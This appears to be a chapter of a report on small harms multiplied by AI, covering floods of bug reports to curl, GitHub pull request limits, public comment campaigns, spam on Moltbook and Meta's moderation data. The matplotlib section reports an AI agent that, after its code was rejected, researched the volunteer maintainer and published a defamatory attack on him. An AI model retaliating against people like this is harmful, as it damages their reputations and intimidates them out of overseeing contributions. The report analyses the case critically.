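| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 5 |
| 90 | 100 | 2 |
| 190 | 200 | 1 |

A volunteer who has ten hours a week and spends half an hour on each review can read only 20 submissions, however many arrive. If the number of poor submissions rises from 90 to 190, the volunteer spends only another half an hour on them. Most of the harm is that nobody reads nine of the ten useful contributions, and adding up the volunteer's lost minutes leaves this out.

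Some poor submissions also do much more harm than others. The first ten waste some time but displace nothing, because the volunteer had time to spare. After the next 20, the volunteer reads only half of the useful submissions. The 190th displaces about a two-hundredth of a useful submission. Its sender could almost truthfully claim to have made no difference, but only because others had already filled the queue.

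These figures assume that everybody carries on as before. Someone with a one in ten chance of a reply may well stop contributing. If half of the useful contributors stopped, the volunteer would see about one useful submission every two weeks, and might reasonably quit too. Many organisations could have this problem. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 examples, from grant proposals to letters to elected officials.

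### A month without reports

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and suggest changes, and maintainers, who are mostly volunteers, decide which to accept. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports of security flaws a week, and that some now got hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours to check, 200 reports would keep one person busy for 10 to 40 working weeks. Many of the people who sent these reports couldn't answer questions about the flaws they claimed to have found.

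One of the projects was curl, a free data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. It had a *bug bounty*, which paid people for finding real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first tried a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four people admitted it, nobody else did. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

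In March, the project returned to HackerOne, the service that handles its reports, but no longer paid for reports. The worthless ones largely stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. These figures imply that curl was learning of more than six times as many vulnerabilities a week as before. But the number of reports that didn't describe real vulnerabilities had also risen by 70% or more, and somebody still had to read them. Nearly all the reports involved AI. People from 27 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

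In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Curl had ended its bounty because of worthless reports, but it closed the channel when most reports were good. The volunteer in the example could have the same problem. If all 200 submissions were useful, 180 would still go unread.

In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers were relieved and had time for neglected changes and documentation. No emergency came up during the break, and Stenberg ignored the one report that someone emailed him. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he would be surprised if they had. The month's closure therefore seems to have done little harm, but this is weak evidence about what a permanent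 one would do.

More reports reached curl in November, when an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The project had asked for the scan. As Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about.

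Most of these reports therefore described something worth fixing. But a correct report can still be a poor use of a maintainer's time. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### Limits on each contributor

Most outsiders propose changes to open-source code by submitting a *pull request* on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. A maintainer reviews the request and either merges it into the project or rejects it. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledged that AI had made pull requests much less work to create, but no less work to review. The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began to arrive on Usenet faster than regular users could teach them the customs. GitHub believes that most contributors mean well.

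GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that projects could turn pull requests off or accept them only from approved collaborators. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a later, milder measure that restricts how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once. Pull requests that a person's AI agent opens count towards that person's limit. A developer at AutoGPT, one of the projects using this measure, said the limits had made the team want to review pull requests again.

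A limit of one submission per person would help the volunteer with 200 submissions if a few people sent most of the poor ones. Suppose ten people each sent one useful submission and another ten each sent 19 poor ones. The limit would leave 20, and the volunteer could read them all. But if 190 people each sent one poor submission, the limit would change nothing. It also doesn't help if one person's agent opens a single pull request in each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is looking into ways to catch this.

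### Comments on public decisions

Public bodies also have to read what strangers send them. Until May 2026, the City of Sydney had never received more than 800 submissions on a development application. Then the operator of a go-kart track that was at risk of losing its lease appealed for help on social media. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that the track's supporters, aided by AI, sent 3,682 submissions. The operator said that council staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words.

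That is only 94 words per submission. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 23 hours, or about three working days, so the 45 days presumably allow for recording and considering each one. The supporters apparently wanted the track to stay, and it would be strange to blame any of them for saying so once. The number of submissions matters most if councillors treat comments as votes, because when comments are easy to write, whoever can organise the most people has an advantage.

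A case in California is more worrying. In 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area considered a plan to phase out gas appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that more than 20,000 comments against the plan had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that the board rejected the plan seven to five.

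It isn't clear that AI wrote any of these comments. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's founder denied using it in this campaign. In a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, run by a different firm, ten people said they had never sent the comments that carried their names. If that is true, whoever sent those comments did something seriously wrong, even if they did it only once and wrote the comment by hand.

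Some public bodies have started to restrict how people can write to them. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over failed requests for information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 and now takes them only by web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal emails in which officials complained that AI-written appeals were so long that staff might miss the point. The official who raised the idea of requiring the form doubted it would help, since people could paste the same text into it. Others worried about applicants with disabilities or little experience of computers.

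The restriction is mild, and the problem also seems to have been minor. One official admitted that the office hadn't seen many such appeals, and a spokesperson said there was no evidence of automated ones. Each appeal also costs €50, so flooding the office with 1,000 of them would cost €50,000.

Even before AI, people could comment on proposed US federal rules in huge numbers. *DOCKET* (2026) analysed 42.3 million of these comments and found that they were still useful. Commenters contributed specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases. If AI agents submitted so many comments that agencies missed the useful ones, the rules would be worse.

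*DOCKET* also asked language models how proposed rules should change. The models mostly made the same points as government and industry commenters, and rarely those of trade unions, campaigners or private individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't help. If people let AI decide what they think of a rule, an agency could get far more comments with a narrower range of views. The test doesn't cover people who already have an opinion and only want help expressing it.

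### Five thousand posts in a minute

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, similar to Reddit. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, analysed 228,684 posts from its first 17 days and classed 18.28% of them as harmful. A language model did the classifying, with the following results:

| Class | What it includes | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Excessive flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience | 12.88% |
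| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.70% |
| Malicious | Scams, password theft, instructions for abuse | 1.48% |
| No class given | Posts flagged as harmful but not sorted further | 0.22% |

Most of the total comes from manipulation, the least certain class. 10a Labs checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about this class, which it warns may include too much. Without manipulation and the unsorted posts, the share falls to 5.2%. The malicious posts are the most reliable part of the count because a security expert reviewed them separately. The study doesn't show how many agents acted on any of the posts.

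10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, which at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute. The site averaged about nine posts a minute over the 17 days, so the peak minute had about as many posts as nine ordinary hours. A person spending 20 seconds on each of those posts would need about 28 hours.

People can use a simple program to post on Moltbook through agents' accounts, and 10a Labs thinks this made the bursts possible. The study is therefore better evidence of what a few people can do to an open channel than of how agents behave when left alone.

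### An attack over rejected code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. The project had labelled the task as a good one for beginners (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because matplotlib wasn't accepting submissions from AI agents. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words, accusing him of prejudice and claiming that the rejection was about "ego and insecurity".

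Shambaugh tells the story in a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it was active at regular intervals, day and night. It apologised the next day but left the attack online. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It later admitted this and withdrew the article.

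The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They gave it little supervision, and when it asked about comments from maintainers, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online. After people complained, the operator told the agent to be more professional and kept it running for another six days.

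The agent's instruction file contained the description "scientific programming God", along with instructions not to let anyone intimidate it and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent.

Reviewing one unwanted pull request is a minor harm, but the attack was not. The target of a false public attack on their character can fairly demand its removal, and perhaps compensation. Shambaugh may have suffered less than others would because he knew how such agents work and could tell that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might come after him. He also had several free hours that day to write a reply. He warned that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

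The volunteer who reads 19 poor submissions a week rejects 988 a year. If one rejection in 1,000 led to such an attack (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one), the volunteer would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one within a year. If attacks became this common, some volunteers would probably start accepting code they ought to reject, and others would leave. Readers might learn to ignore online attacks on maintainers, which would protect people like Shambaugh, but also maintainers who deserve criticism.

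### Malice, carelessness and disobedience

Most of the operators in this section probably didn't intend harm, unlike someone who posts instructions on Moltbook to steal passwords. In late August 2026, an agent called Kudzu emailed the news site 404 Media to disagree with one of its articles. Koebler reports that Kudzu's creator had told it to earn money, and that it had earned nothing after using $147.17 worth of computing. The creator seems to have given the agent a goal and an email account without considering who would hear from it, and nothing suggests they wanted to annoy journalists.

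A third possibility is that an agent does something its operator forbade or would never have wanted. MJ Rathbun may be an example, though not a clear one. An operator who tells an agent to answer critics by itself and never to back down can't be very surprised when it starts a conflict. The operator would have had a better excuse if they had told the agent to show them any post about a named person before publishing it, and it had published one without doing so.

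These differences matter most for how we may treat the operator. Someone who sets out to steal passwords deserves a penalty for the first attempt, while a careless operator might at first deserve only a warning. The six days after the attack are the hardest part of the matplotlib case to excuse, because by then the operator knew what the agent had done.

Submitters' intentions matter much less for prevention. A project can reasonably limit everyone's submissions without first finding out who meant well, just as Usenet's volunteers cancelled extra copies of a message regardless of why they were posted.

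### Agents for everyone

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets almost anyone set up an AI agent, according to Axios. Koebler notes that people can give such software access to their email, phone and bank accounts, and it can then act for them online. By late February 2026, Moltbook alone hosted more than 1.5 million agents, though people had written some of those accounts' posts.

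Suppose that ten million people each had an agent that could send email. Most would presumably use it for their own errands, but even a rare request would add up. If one in 1,000 asked an agent to send a single comment on the same public proposal, the authority would receive 10,000 comments, nearly three times as many as Sydney did. If one in 100,000 had an agent look for flaws in the same piece of software each week and send a single report, its maintainers would receive 100 reports a week. Checking them would be a full-time job for five people if each report took two hours.

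### Whom a closed channel keeps out

AI also helps people send things that are worth reading. Aisle, a security company, used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Developers on GitHub merged about 25 million pull requests a month in early 2023 and now merge over 90 million. Someone chose to accept each one, so much of the growth is probably work that people wanted.

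Other people could hardly have taken part without AI. heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* points out that people with no background in computer science can now propose changes to software. GitHub accepts that the effort of contributing used to keep out some people with good ideas. The same is probably true of complaints to public bodies. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, argues that complaints to the US consumer finance regulator rose steeply because ordinary people used AI to file them. If so, many people with a real grievance may previously have given up before they finished the form.

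Restrictions tend to affect newcomers first. Regular contributors are already on the trusted list, and persistent spammers can open new accounts, but honest beginners may lack the contacts and patience to get in. In July 2026, anyone who had found a dangerous flaw in curl had to wait until August to report it unless they had a support contract.

An open channel isn't much use to newcomers when it is overwhelmed. In the volunteer's worst week, each useful submission has a one in ten chance of being read. Suppose the volunteer already knows six of the ten useful contributors and decides to accept submissions only from them. Six useful submissions are now read instead of one on average, but the other four contributors lose the small chance they had. Over the years, some of the six will move on, and the volunteer will have no way to meet anyone who could replace them. Some projects try to avoid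 this by letting maintainers vouch for newcomers, but a newcomer still has to find a maintainer who is willing to talk to a stranger.

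## What platform enforcement data show

A volunteer who gets too many submissions can stop accepting them, but a social network can't do that without shutting down. Large platforms let almost anyone post, and they delete some of the posts afterwards. Their published figures on these deletions run into the billions. Most of the figures count what a company did, which can be quite different from what its users experienced, so they may be weaker evidence of how much minor harm people do to each other online than their size suggests.

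### What the companies count

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which covers Facebook and Instagram, includes most of the usual measures.

| Measure | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Posts and comments that the company removed or otherwise acted on | Anything it missed |
| Proactive rate | Share of the violations it acted on that it found before a user reported them | Whether anybody saw them first |
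| Restored content | Removals that the company later reversed, often after an appeal | Mistakes that nobody noticed or appealed |
| Precision | Correct removals as a share of all removals | Rule-breaking content that stayed up |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content | Who saw it, and how much it hurt them |

Suppose people post 1,000 abusive comments on a platform. The company removes 600 of them, including 540 that nobody had reported, and also deletes 60 harmless comments by mistake. It can announce 660 removals, a precision of 91% and a proactive rate of 90%, although 400 abusive comments are still up.

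Fake accounts show how much a proactive rate can leave out. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Yet in a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter were fake. Both figures can be right because the 99.9% is a share of the fake accounts that Meta caught, not of all fake accounts.

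### One view in 1,400

Prevalence comes closest to measuring harm because it is based on what people see. Meta estimates it by labeling violations in samples of content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), bullying and harassment made up 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook at the end of 2024.

Even a 0.07% prevalence of bullying amounts to 700,000 views in every billion, or about one in 1,400. Someone who looks at 300 posts and comments a day would come across bullying about every five days.

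Prevalence is an average, so it doesn't show whether many people were each harmed once or fewer people were each harmed many times. The 700,000 views could come from 700,000 people who each saw one insult aimed at a stranger, or from 7,000 people who each read 100 insults aimed at themselves, and prevalence would be the same.

Counting views also gives more weight to content with a larger audience. A cruel joke about a celebrity that a million people see counts a million times as much as a message that only its target reads, though the message may hurt far more than any one view of the joke.

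Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the prevalence measure for bullying includes only cases that someone can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. But context often makes a minor harm serious. A reviewer who saw the word "liar" under one of Maria Ressa's posts would probably not call it harassment, and wouldn't know that it was the ninetieth message of the hour. Meta also allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals, so some of what a journalist receives breaks no rule.

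### Why removals rise and fall

In the second quarter of 2020, Instagram removed 3.3 million posts for hate speech, four times as many as in the previous quarter. AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled* reports that Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, attributed the increase to better detection rather than more hate speech. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that the company found before users reported them, suggests he was largely right. It rose from 44.5% to 84.2%, which implies that the company's own systems found about 2.8 million posts, up from 360,000. The number that users reported first rose much less, from about 450,000 to 520,000.

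Removals can also rise because attackers make more attempts. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook had taken down 2.2 billion fake accounts, nearly as many as it had active users, and that the company blamed an increase in automated attacks. Facebook typically caught these accounts within minutes of sign-up, so most can't have bothered many people. An attacker who loses an account that quickly can have a program create another, and each account removed adds to the count.

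Sometimes enforcement figures change because of a platform's own systems. Meta reported that in early 2025 it acted on more spam on Instagram because it had adjusted its detection technology, and on less content from dangerous organisations on Facebook because of a bug.

Even the direction of a trend may depend on the quarters compared. Facebook removed a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, 58% more than a year earlier but 29% fewer than in the previous quarter.

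### Spam and harassment side by side

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives figures for spam and bullying in the same two quarters:

| Meta acted on | January to March 2024 | January to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam items per item of bullying | 55 | 72 | |

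The 72-fold difference probably overstates how much more common spam is than bullying, because a larger share of bullying goes uncounted. Spam is easier to find, since much of it is the same thing posted many times, often by a program. Meta says bullying is harder for its technology to detect because it is so personal, and the company relies partly on users to report it.

The items also do different amounts of harm. If each spam post wastes 20 seconds of one reader's time, the 366 million posts do as much total harm as 5.1 million insults that each take up 24 minutes of the target's time. A nasty public insult can easily upset someone for longer than that, and many of the spam posts presumably had no readers. On these assumptions, bullying could well be the greater harm even if the harms are simply added up. However, a spam post that fools a thousand people does far more harm than one that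 wastes 20 seconds.

Meta says in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that the amount of spam it acts on depends on spammers' tactics and its own ability to detect them. This makes the spam count particularly unstable. It was 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 and later fell by half.

In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok's American business removed more than 14 million fake accounts and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts (Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*). The spam accounts did no harm to other users because they were never created, but they are evidence that someone can attempt to create spam accounts on an enormous scale and that the company has to keep paying for its defences.

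TikTok's figures are not directly comparable with Facebook's because they cover one country rather than the world. Facebook's count of 2.2 billion accounts removed in 2019 also excludes accounts it blocked at sign-up, so a company that blocks more accounts at that stage will appear to have fewer to remove.

### Meta decides to look for less

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's announcement on January 7, 2025, that the company would stop using its filters to scan for every kind of violation. The filters would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, and Meta would wait for a report before acting on lesser ones. It would also require more confidence that content broke a rule before removing it.

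Meta made this decision about minor harms because of another minor harm, the mistaken removal of harmless content. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Someone whose harmless comment is removed loses very little, but mistakes at this rate could do a small harm to each of hundreds of thousands of people a day.

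Leaving more insults up to avoid deleting harmless comments is easier to justify when more of the removals are wrong. If one removal in ten is wrong, a company that stopped all removals would leave up nine bad posts for each mistake it avoided. If two in ten are wrong, it would leave up four. Meta stopped only some removals. It says it audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. Turning off a system that is wrong half the time is a much better tradeoff, because it leaves up only one bad post for each mistake avoided.

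Waiting for reports also makes sense for some kinds of bullying. The target usually knows whether a rude remark was a friend's joke, which is hard for a filter to detect.

But the people who suffer most from minor harms are badly placed to report them. At one point Ressa was getting 90 or more hate messages an hour. If each report took 15 seconds, she would have needed more than 22 minutes of every hour to report them all. When the harm is spread across many people, each has little reason to report it, because a report mostly benefits later readers.

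Meta made an exception for teenagers. It still looks for bullying aimed at them and hides it without waiting for a complaint. The company evidently accepts that a harm it considers minor for most adults may not be minor for everyone.

Meta has become more lenient towards people who break a rule for the first time. According to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), users can have their first strike for a non-severe violation removed if they complete a short course on the rules. Over three months, 80% of the Facebook users who started the course finished it. Nearly half of those who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule. Meta takes this as proof that many violations are unintentional, though users hoping to clear their record have a motive to say they didn't know.

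### What happened to prevalence

In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, or about 100,000 more views in every billion. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) noted another increase in bullying on Facebook. The company said this was largely due to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, which would mean that the bullying was already there and Meta had failed to count it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) found prevalence steady in most areas in the first half of 2026 and did not list bullying among the exceptions. Bullying was not among the exceptions Meta listed for the last quarter of 2025 either.

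So there was no surge in the kind of bullying that Meta measures. But the history of another category, violent and graphic content, is a reason not to rely too heavily on these figures:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training and review for those who label the samples |
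| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The measured figure tripled in a year and a half. Each explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase Facebook users would have noticed. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta had already attributed one increase in this category to better labelling.

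The measurement may also have changed again. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help estimate prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. A steady figure for bullying in 2026 could therefore mean that little changed, or that changes in behaviour and measurement cancelled each other out.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals?

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and in August it reported a reduction of more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the first figure.

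The digital rights group SMEX argues that mistakes dropped partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. If a company makes 1,000 removals and 15% are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it makes only 500 removals at the same error rate, it halves its mistakes to 75. To make fewer than 38, it would also have to halve its error rate. So unless Meta's removals in the United States fell by three quarters, it must also have become more accurate.

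Precision is a better test because removing less content doesn't by itself improve it. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80–90%. In the third quarter of 2025, precision worldwide was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and by the end of June 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This suggests a real but fairly modest improvement. The comparison is rough because the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks, and the later figures may include them.

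At 90% precision, a company that removes a million posts and comments a day wrongly removes about 100,000 of them. Meta was removing more than a million a day in December 2024. Meta instead emphasizes that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

A single fault in automated moderation can also cause errors across a whole platform at once, just as a thousand copies of one model would repeat the same mistakes. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

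These figures cover content, and losing an account is usually worse than losing a comment. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

### Abuse of members of Congress

The strongest evidence against Meta's decision comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had opposed it from the start. As The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) explains, the group analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* gives the results:

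| Comments that broke Meta's rules on | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times |

Together, these average just over one abusive comment a day for each politician before the change and just over four a day afterwards. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment of the Jewish members of Congress (ADL, 2025).

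Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both claims could be true. If Facebook had a trillion content views in six months and each of the 53,100 additional comments had 1,000 views, those comments would raise the share of abusive views by about 0.005 percentage points. Meta publishes prevalence as a range, from 0.07% to 0.08%, so an increase that small could easily go unnoticed. The amount of abuse a hundred people receive can therefore triple without visibly changing prevalence.

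It is harder to say whether the policy caused the increase. Meta announced it two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and people may have become angrier with politicians for reasons unrelated to Facebook's filters. The same politicians may also have received more comments of every kind.

The pattern of the increase doesn't settle the question either. Threats of murder increased more than insults, even though Meta said it would keep scanning for severe violations. Perhaps Meta also relaxed its filters for threats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that the changes could halt enforcement in areas that included incitement to violence. But a more heated political climate could produce the same pattern.

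Researchers would need a control group to separate these explanations. They could count comments about the same 100 politicians on a platform that hadn't changed its rules. If abuse had also tripled there, Meta's policy would be a poor explanation. Better still, Meta could have kept the old filters on a randomly chosen half of the politicians' pages.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was, but not how users behaved. If the same is true of Facebook, weaker filters would let people see more abuse without making anyone more abusive. The added abuse would still matter to a politician reading the comments, but a rise in the number of abusive comments still online would be weak evidence that people had started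 writing more of them.

Without a control group, it seems safe to conclude only that Meta made fewer mistakes and that bullying on Facebook overall didn't rise by much. Some prominent people received far more abuse at the same time, and the policy is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Chatbot spam and complaints about AI

Few of these figures show how much of the spam or abuse came from AI. In July 2026, the social network X posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that the updates showed how AI-generated spam evolves and how X counters it. Watching spammers change tactics within a day is good evidence that they adapt quickly. Judging whether the campaign helped users would require data on how much chatbot spam they saw in the weeks before and after it.

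Researchers can also study what people complain about. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for harms connected with AI. They used the 575,000 posts it selected to build a list of 12 categories of harm with 47 subdivisions. Concerns that grew over the period included breaches of privacy and security by AI agents, workplaces that adopted AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion.

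The model also labelled each harm as high, moderate or low in severity, based on how serious the person posting seemed to think it was. This is useful for studying minor harms, because an incident database would usually leave out merely annoying ones. But the labels measure the person's reaction, so a furious post about a trivial nuisance could count as severe.

The researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. They found that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. If these samples are typical, about 400,000 of the 575,000 selected posts are about AI harms. The model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected, so it could also have missed about 100,000 relevant posts, though that number is very uncertain because it is based on a single error in a sample of 50.

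For unwanted messages, the study's exclusions matter more than its error rate. It covers only posts of at least 50 words, and hardly anyone writes that much about an email that took 20 seconds to delete. It leaves out comments, where people are more likely to complain in passing. It also leaves out posts that complain about "bots" without mentioning an AI capability, because the word can refer to very simple programs. These choices are reasonable for a study of AI, but together they probably remove much of the everyday irritation with automated messages.

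### Forty insults on four platforms

Suppose somebody receives ten insults a day on each of four social networks. Each company may count the insults it finds, and its prevalence figure may include the views they get. But neither figure shows that one person received them all, and even a company that kept a total for each user would count only ten of the 40. Insults sent by email or private message elsewhere would add to the burden but not appear in any of the four companies' figures.

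Recipients could count the insults they get, as Jeff Sebo roughly did with the iLands emails. Researchers could ask a random sample of people to do the same across all their accounts for a month. This would show how many people get a few unwanted messages and how many get hundreds, which matters more for judging the harm than how many billions a company deleted.

A recipient's record wouldn't reliably show who or what wrote the messages. Meta's definition of spam covers posts by bots and scripts and posts that people coordinate through several accounts, so its spam total doesn't separate software from people. Its count of fake accounts doesn't separate them either.

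Readers of a post often can't tell who was using the AI. Rowe and colleagues' model got this right only 67% of the time, its lowest accuracy on any of the six features it coded. The human reviewers also agreed least about this feature, because many posts were too vague.

Enforcement figures may not include an AI agent that openly identifies itself and sends one polite offer, because its account needn't be fake and its message is neither bullying nor obviously spam. If a million such agents each wrote to the same few hundred people, a platform could truthfully report that it had found no violations.

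## How much may be done to stop small harms

Suppose a platform identified every operator whose agent had written to those few hundred people. It could warn the operators, slow their agents down, close their accounts or take them to court. Proof that the operators had acted wrongly wouldn't settle which of these responses would be fair. Someone who drops chewing gum on the pavement clearly does wrong, but nobody may break his arm to stop him. It is less clear what others may do to stop him if he is about to drop a million pieces.

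### Defence against the torturers

In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) asks how much we may harm somebody who would otherwise do a tiny harm to each of very many people. He borrows Parfit's torturers but assumes that a victim can barely feel each electric shock. One shock is a negligible annoyance that lasts eight hours, while a thousand at once are agony. He adds a group he calls the Inflictors, who each shock different people, so nobody gets more than one shock.

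In each case, a thousand malicious people are about to press their buttons, and each will cause a thousand small pains. The last column gives McMahan's view of what a bystander may do if they can stop only one of these people.

| | Who gets the thousand pains | What each victim suffers in total | What may be done to stop one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Torturer | One victim | Agony | Kill him |
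| Harmless Torturer | A thousand victims, whom 999 others are also shocking | Agony | Perhaps break his fingers or wrists, but not kill him |
| Inflictor | A thousand people whom nobody else is shocking | A barely noticeable pain | Less than giving her a hundred of the same pains at once |

All three cause the same total amount of pain, so the total can't explain the differences. McMahan thinks the total matters very little unless the act causes a serious harm to somebody or adds to one. He argues that even an Inflictor with five thousand victims would act less wrongly than a Harmless Torturer.

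What we may do to a Harmless Torturer therefore depends on what the others are doing. If somebody has already stopped 500 of them, we may do less to the next one, because his victims will suffer less. If somebody has stopped 999, the last one is in the same position as the Inflictor, and we may treat him no more harshly than her. If our only choice were to kill all thousand or none, McMahan thinks it would be permissible to kill them all, although it would be wrong to kill any one of them alone. Each death would help spare a thousand innocent people from agony, and each torturer could have avoided being killed, without sacrificing anything, by not pressing his button.

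Some philosophers told McMahan that no Harmless Torturer may be killed, because none causes anyone more than trivial pain. He replies that the Traditional Torturers could then protect themselves by rewiring their buttons, without reducing their victims' suffering. Yet he accepts that dividing up a harm can sometimes protect the people who inflict it. If a thousand people each give one small shock to the same victim, killing them all would destroy 30,000 to 50,000 years of life to prevent eight hours of agony. McMahan can't believe that this would be proportionate, even if they had divided up the work specifically to protect themselves.

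The hardest case is one in which the bystander can kill any number of the thousand. Each additional death relieves each victim of only one small pain, so it always seems better to kill one fewer, all the way down to none. This is much like the self-torturer's problem, and McMahan's answer is similar to the usual answer to that problem. He thinks killing ten would be unjustified because it would hardly help anyone, and killing 990 would be too many. Any number well between these is permissible, in his view, though no single number is best.

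### An Inflictor with an email account

McMahan's cases fit the three patterns quite well, though he doesn't discuss email. An operator whose agent sends one polite offer to each of ten million strangers resembles an Inflictor. An operator who sends thousands of messages to one person is closer to a Traditional Torturer. People who each knowingly add one message to an inbox that is already unusable are closer to the Harmless Torturers. On this view, the fact that the first operator's messages reach ten million strangers doesn't justify drastic action against that operator.

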